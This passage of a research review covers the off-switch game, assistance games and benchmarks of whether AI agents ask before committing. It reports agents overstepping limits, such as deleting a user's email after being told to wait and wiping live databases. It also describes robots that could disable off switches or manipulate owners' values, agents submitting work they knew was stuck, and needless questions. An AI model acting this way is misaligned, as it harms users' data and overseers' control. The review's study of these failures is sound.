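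Delay also does not always leave the most flexibility. Narain and colleagues discuss a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price can lead the firm to buy more or fewer machines, depending on how easily workers can replace machines and on the returns to scale. They therefore define the irreversibility effect as a move towards the choice that leaves the most room for later decisions, which need not be the smallest investment. They argue that the effect, defined this way, holds more widely than earlier papers had suggested and that the exceptions are special cases. For an AI system, too, the cautious first step may be to do more, such as making an extra copy of a file before anyone changes it.

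### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system starts with a probability for each possible reward function and learns from what the person says and does. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues studied a digital assistant that must infer its user's goal. Two years later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added a person who also acts strategically, for example by teaching the system, and called the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

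Rohin Shah and colleagues explained in 2020 how this differs from learning a person's preferences before acting on them. Their example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. It makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

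A system with separate learning and acting phases can't form this plan, because it would have to ask its question before it started to cook. An assistant that plans learning and acting together can ask partway through cooking. It can also skip questions that won't affect its actions, such as where Alice would hide if Martians landed. And it can learn while it works, so if Alice starts to collect ingredients for baking, it can fetch the mixing bowl without asking.

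The crust corresponds to indexing the archive. The index is useful under every candidate value, and waiting wastes less time because the robot works on it until Alice returns.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same idea to ask when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value U to the person it doesn't know. It can:

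- act immediately, which gives U;
- switch itself off, which gives 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the person is rational, they allow the action exactly when U is positive. Compared with acting immediately, waiting then avoids the losses when U is negative. Compared with switching itself off, it adds the gains when U is positive. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

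the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)],

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

In the archive example, suppose the action is deleting the files and keeping them counts as 0. Then U is 6 if space matters and −26 if provenance does. With π = 10%, the two averages are 5.4 and 2.6. The incentive to wait is 2.6, the same as the quasi-option value found above.

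The result depends on averages. In the worst case, a robot that waits is guaranteed only 0, because U might be negative, and switching itself off guarantees the same. The worst-case criterion therefore gives the robot a reason not to act alone, but no reason to prefer asking to doing nothing. Minimizing regret does give it a reason to ask, because a robot that switches itself off may miss a large benefit.

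#### People who make mistakes

A person may also switch the robot off by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that mistakes are less likely when more is at stake. Suppose the archive's owner approves a good deletion only 88% of the time and practically never approves a bad one. The average gains over keeping the files are:

| Chance that provenance matters | Delete without asking | Ask a perfectly rational owner | Ask an owner who makes mistakes |
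|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.80 | 5.40 | 4.75 |
| 5% | 4.40 | 5.70 | 5.02 |
| 2% | 5.36 | 5.88 | 5.17 |

At 2%, the assistant does better on average by not asking. The owner errs only by refusing good deletions, which is the safer kind of mistake, but these errors are enough to remove the assistant's incentive to defer.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to wait is

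σ² × the average slope of the approval curve − |μ| × the chance that the person overrules the robot.

The approval curve shows how the chance of approval rises with U, so its slope measures how closely the person's decisions follow their interests. The last term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. As σ approaches zero, only the last term remains, so a robot that is certain about U has no reason to wait unless the person is perfectly rational.

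For some systems this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain behaves the same way.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value of what it did, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

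### Asking before side effects

The off-switch game gives the robot a reason to wait but no rule for deciding which steps it can take without waiting. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed such a rule in 2018 in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. It divides the environment's features into three groups: those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those the user has not mentioned. The robot treats the last group as forbidden until the user gives permission.

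In one example, a robot has to reach a switch in another room as quickly as possible. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot first computes the best route for each combination of permissions that could matter. It finds that it doesn't need to ask about one of the boxes and one of the doors, because no best route would affect them. It then asks one question about a limited number of the remaining features, choosing the question that minimises worst-case regret.

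At worst, a badly chosen question makes the robot's route slower than necessary. The route stays safe because it changes only what the user has allowed. In the main tests, the researchers placed ten carpets at random on a six-by-six grid and made sure that one route avoided all of them, so the robot could always reach the switch without asking.

The rule is stricter than requiring a step to be harmless on average. Even a 1% chance that the user minds rules out a change, however useful it would be. If nobody has mentioned many of the features, such a robot might be able to do very little.

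### Results since 2025

These early results were for small models with one decision or a simple grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that researchers had studied assistance games only in simple settings, and presents a method for solving larger ones. It argues that assistance games suit AI assistants better than current training methods do, because the games represent both the user's part in the task and the assistant's uncertainty about the goal.

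*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the off-switch game by having the person first communicate some preferences. The robot then uses a statistical model to estimate the person's utilities before it acts, defers or does nothing. As in earlier work, the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, and if the person's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that developers should not estimate the person's utilities with models that ignore uncertainty.

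*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated interaction between a person and an assistant. In each round, the person knows their current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before it responds. The two learn together, and the paper measures their shortfall against the best pair of policies they could have followed from the start. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with proven limits on this shortfall.

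All of these models specify what a system should do if its uncertainty is correct and the person's responses are informative. The archive example can show how much their recommendations depend on these conditions.

### Whether an answer comes and is accurate

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, states that delay can be better than acting now only if the decision maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action to become more beneficial. If the archive's owner never replies, the assistant has lost time and knows no more than it did before.

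Asking the owner still helps on average, even if the owner doesn't always reply. Suppose the owner replies 80% of the time, and the assistant keeps the files if there is no reply. The average result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 if space matters, and the result is always 10 if provenance matters. But a strict worst-case guarantee has to cover the case of no reply, so it is no better than the guarantee from committing at the start.

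Wrong answers are more dangerous than missing ones. If the owner cares about provenance but the assistant understands "space", it deletes the files and the result is −16. The next table compares an assistant that always follows the answer with one that deletes only some of the old versions when the answer is "space". In both cases, the answer is wrong with a known probability, whichever value is correct. The figures are the lower of the two average results, before subtracting the penalty for delay.

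| Chance of a wrong answer | Follow the answer fully | Share deleted after "space", if cautious | Result of the cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 100% | 10.00 |
| 5% | 8.70 | 86% | 8.89 |
| 10% | 7.40 | 75% | 8.05 |
| 20% | 4.80 | 60% | 6.88 |
| 50% | −3.00 | 37.5% | 5.13 |

At an error rate of 20%, an assistant that takes every answer literally does worse than one that never asks and deletes 3/16 of the files. The warehouse rules that treated demand estimates as exact failed for a similar reason. At every error rate below 50%, the cautious plan does better than never asking.

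Interpreting behaviour is harder than interpreting a direct answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot can infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy, because the policy determines how likely the action is under each goal. Alice taking out cherries is strong evidence about the pie if she does it because she knows the robot is watching, but weak evidence if she often eats cherries while she cooks.

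### Whether the system can influence the answer

The calculations assume that the owner's values stay the same whatever the assistant does. If the assistant can change them, it may have a reason to do so. Suppose keeping the files adds only 4 when provenance matters, so that the best total is 8, compared with 10 when space matters. An assistant that maximises its score under the owner's final values would gain 2 by persuading an owner who cares about provenance to care about space instead. It could do this by filling the disk or through how it words the question. The simulated shopping assistant in the previous section affected the outcome merely by choosing what to ask.

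Telling the system to serve the person's initial values doesn't help. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) illustrates this with a cooking game in which people come to enjoy whatever they do often. At first, the human player cares only about delivering finished soups. The player might wander over to the onions, put one in a pot and begin to like that task too. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences would block the way to the onions to prevent this change.

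Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round but assume that the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can't influence it. Their guarantees therefore don't cover systems that can influence preferences.

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, but a system may also have other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

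### Whether waiting is neutral and affordable

A person who wants records destroyed may regard even a backup as harmful. If the archive contains personal data that the owner has promised to erase, copying the archive is a mistake, and the assistant can only index it. Adding more values to Θ can shrink the set of acceptable first steps, but omitting any makes the guarantee less reliable.

Sometimes an AI system's only acceptable step is to ask the user. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* considers a robot that cannot reach a switch without affecting something the user may care about, so it must ask before it moves. The paper looks for the questioning strategy that needs the fewest questions, on average, to find a safe route or prove that none exists.

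Doing nothing can also be irreversible. A company that waits to install pollution controls avoids an expense it can't recover, but the pollution that builds up in the meantime may do permanent damage. In the archive, if the assistant keeps the files while it waits, the disk might fill up and new records would be lost.

If each day of waiting causes a loss of 0.5, an assistant that can only delete everything or keep everything should wait up to 12 days for an answer. If it can delete 3/16 of the files, the limit is just under 10 days. Both limits apply only if the owner cares about space alone or provenance alone.

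Reversibility is a matter of degree, as the essay on option value emphasises, and a partly reversible step can be better than a fully reversible or an irreversible one. Suppose the assistant can compress the old versions, which adds 5 whichever value is correct. It then guarantees 9 without asking, and waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the payoff by less than 1. A system can therefore look for an action that makes the decision less important before it asks a person to decide.

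### Objections to the approach

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a person has a utility function and that the system only has to find out which one. If some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them, no such function exists. The owner might care about both space and provenance but have no exchange rate between them, in which case no answer would reveal q.

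Deferral needs less than this, though. The owner can rule out some actions by saying "don't delete anything from before 2010", without having any value of q in mind. Zhang and colleagues' robot works this way, asking for permissions rather than a complete ranking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and argues that AI systems should be able to represent preferences that leave some options unranked. The objection is still right about the numbers in the archive example, which have no meaning without a common scale. It also describes a case where waiting may not help, because the person may be no more able to decide later than now.

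Even when the ranking of options is clear under each candidate value, comparing results across values requires a further assumption. If the figures for provenance were ten times as large, the owner's preferences under each value would be the same, but the best lottery would delete with probability 0.36 instead of 0.19. This is a serious problem for a system that commits without asking. A system that asks and gets an answer needs to compare options only under the value the answer reveals, but it still has to judge whether the answer is worth the delay.

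Another objection is that the deference may not last. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants, so its incentive to defer shrinks as it learns. If it learns correctly, this does little harm, because it will do what the person wants anyway. If its set of candidate values leaves out the true one, it may become confident in a wrong answer and stop deferring when correction matters most. A fixed rule that requires permission for irreversible actions doesn't have this weakness, but it gives up the benefits of letting the system act independently when it is right.

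These models also differ from current AI systems. An assistance game specifies the system's beliefs and has it choose the best action given those beliefs. Current systems are neural networks trained on examples and feedback, and many different internal processes can produce the same behaviour in training. A network may ask questions in familiar situations without representing any uncertainty about what people value, and then act without asking in an unfamiliar one. Only tests can show whether a trained model waits when, according to the theory, it should.

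## How often current AI agents ask before they commit

Researchers usually test whether AI agents ask before they commit by taking a task with complete instructions, removing some details and giving the agent a way to ask for them. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files or query a database. In early 2026 the leading agents mostly guessed the missing details. The best agents at the end of the year ask far more useful questions, but often stop before they have all the information they need.

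### Tests with missing details

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from reports of software problems and found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites similar results from other tests. In one, ten models tended to ask too little, especially as conversations got longer. In another, agents that lacked a value needed to run a tool tended to make one up.

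*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks in which guessing almost never works. Half the tasks involve changing software and half writing database queries. Each task is missing three to five pieces of information, such as the definition of "overcrowded" in a request to list overcrowded schools. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies missing information only if the question targets it.

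Most gaps come to light only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had nothing but the task description. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
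|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The test is demanding because a single unresolved gap makes the solution wrong. If an agent has a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it finds all four only 13% of the time. With a 90% chance per gap, that rises to 66%.

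Newer models do much better on the same test. In early December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. Part of the rise may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of all tasks in the original results but scores 38% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard covers only runs in which the agent has to ask, so the remaining failures could be missed questions or ordinary mistakes.

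### Failing to notice and failing to wait

An agent can act too early because it doesn't notice that something is missing, or because it notices but acts anyway. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs and found both problems.

The two GPT models mostly failed to notice the gaps. They asked about only 14% to 27% of them and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. They failed in much the same way even when given a way to ask.

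Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised a problem without acting on it. The study sorted failures into tool use, logic and alignment. In 45% of this model's alignment failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Getting better at detecting gaps would not be enough for such a model.

### Stopping too soon

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs from Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent decides how long to question a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. Because the agent is instructed to clarify important details, the test measures how well agents ask, not whether they would ask without being told to.

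GPT-6 Astra delivered working software for 67% of the projects, Claude Opus 5 for 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 for 60%. The agents could ask unlimited questions but ended the conversation early. By then they had obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model. They later gave wrong accounts of 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

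Li and colleagues compared four conditions for the two cheapest models. The figures are the shares of projects completed:

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed during coding | Questions only before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking before coding recovered more than half of the loss caused by missing requirements. Agents that could also ask during coding did much worse. In an optimization model, this extra freedom could never worsen the best plan, because the planner could still ask everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may confuse assumptions they have since abandoned with current requirements. Stronger models might handle late answers better.

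### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one kind of information from each task and supplied it partway through, without waiting for the agent to ask. In short tasks of 6 to 20 actions, four models had the following average success rates, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the information arrives | Goal missing | Data source missing |
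|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal after a tenth of the work raises the success rate by 38 percentage points, but learning it after three-tenths adds only 10. By then, the agent has built on a guess. Information about the data source helps less at first, but its benefit declines more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some of it by exploring. Each average covers 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the small differences mean little.

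Gulati and colleagues found that in software repair, telling the agent about a missing rule after it had done 90% of the work raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. Their results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none.

Another experiment ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which the agent could decide whether to ask for missing information. A single question was enough to obtain it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, too late to be of much use if the goal was unclear. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may time their questions better.

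### Unnecessary questions and gaps the user can't fill

Asking wastes the user's time if the agent could find the answer itself, and it doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. But most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but an agent can find out by reading the records.

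Liu and colleagues studied 100 real coding conversations and found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent that examined the project could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. Asking few questions is therefore not always a fault, as long as the agent looks for the answers elsewhere.

Current models often don't ask before they commit. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the user knows only part of what is required and the project contains evidence of the rest. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the user's partial instruction than with a full one. Letting the models submit up to four times, with the user describing a problem after each failure, did not close the gap. Telling them to treat the instruction as evidence, instead of following it literally, raised their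 scores by 16 to 34 points.

Some tests penalise excessive questions directly. Trinh and colleagues score agents by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps they find and the share of their questions that target a gap. This score is low if either share is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. *AgentAbstain* pairs each task in which the agent should ask with a similar one in which it should act, so an agent can't do well by always asking.

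### Pauses in everyday use

Anthropic has published figures from Claude Code, its coding agent, for late 2025 and early 2026. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. The most common reasons for each were:

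| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
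| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

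These figures show how often Claude Code pauses, but not how often it failed to pause when it should have. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Some of the interruptions to supply missing details may have been cases where Claude should have asked for them.

User complaints give some idea of how often agents fail to ask before acting. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in ways the user did not expect. In 276 of them, the agent took a consequential step without asking. In 81, it asked when it should have gone ahead. People are more likely to write about a deleted file than an annoying question, so these counts don't establish that missed questions are more than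 three times as common as unnecessary ones. The failures that 73 surveyed users had experienced most often also differed from those that appeared most often on Reddit.

### Irreversible steps without permission

Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, could not be undone. About 80% of all the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval.

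SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an agent that began deleting email in February 2026 after its user had told it to wait. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction when it condensed its working memory. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

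Yue had already said what she wanted, so in this case the agent had no ambiguity to notice. The rule existed only as text in the agent's memory. If the email software had required her approval for each deletion, the rule would have held even if the agent forgot it.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a second incident, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. Limited permissions or a complete backup would have helped, but a requirement to ask when uncertain might not have, since the agent thought it was working on a copy.

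Users can't always step in quickly enough to stop an agent. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs in October 2026. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) bases its test scenarios on 44 real cases. Most of the scenario types involve ordinary pressures an agent might meet at work, and only two involve malicious instructions.

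OpenAI says it responded to a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by introducing stricter controls on training and testing and building a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the newer model is significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as losing data. It also cautions that a lack of failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise that they are being tested.

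### Training models to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models simply told to ask for clarification either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises another model's estimated probability of the correct answer. If the reply raises it from 10% to 40%, the gain is ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. A separate reward or penalty, based on whether the query was really ambiguous, discourages needless questions. On three tests, a small model trained this way outperformed the best existing method, which used a larger model.

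Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward. Each question that targets a gap earns 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question costs 0.1. At the end, the model also earns the fraction of gaps it has found. Suppose a task has four gaps and the rewards are added together:

| Questions asked | Gaps found | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.6 |

Finding one more gap is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question is worth asking if its chance of finding one is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A higher penalty would make the model ask less.

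After training on 120 tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests the model learned something general about when to ask.

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), rewarding useful questions raised a model's score on writing tasks from 0.50 to 0.65. Training the same model to imitate example conversations instead lowered the score to 0.46. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that a similar reward-based method achieved a success rate 80% higher than the original model's.

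Most of this training relies on simulated users, who may be easier to question than real ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that a good question must be about something that affects the result, and the user must be able to answer it. The simulated colleague in Trinh and colleagues' experiment can supply every missing detail, so a model trained with it gets no practice judging what a real user would know.
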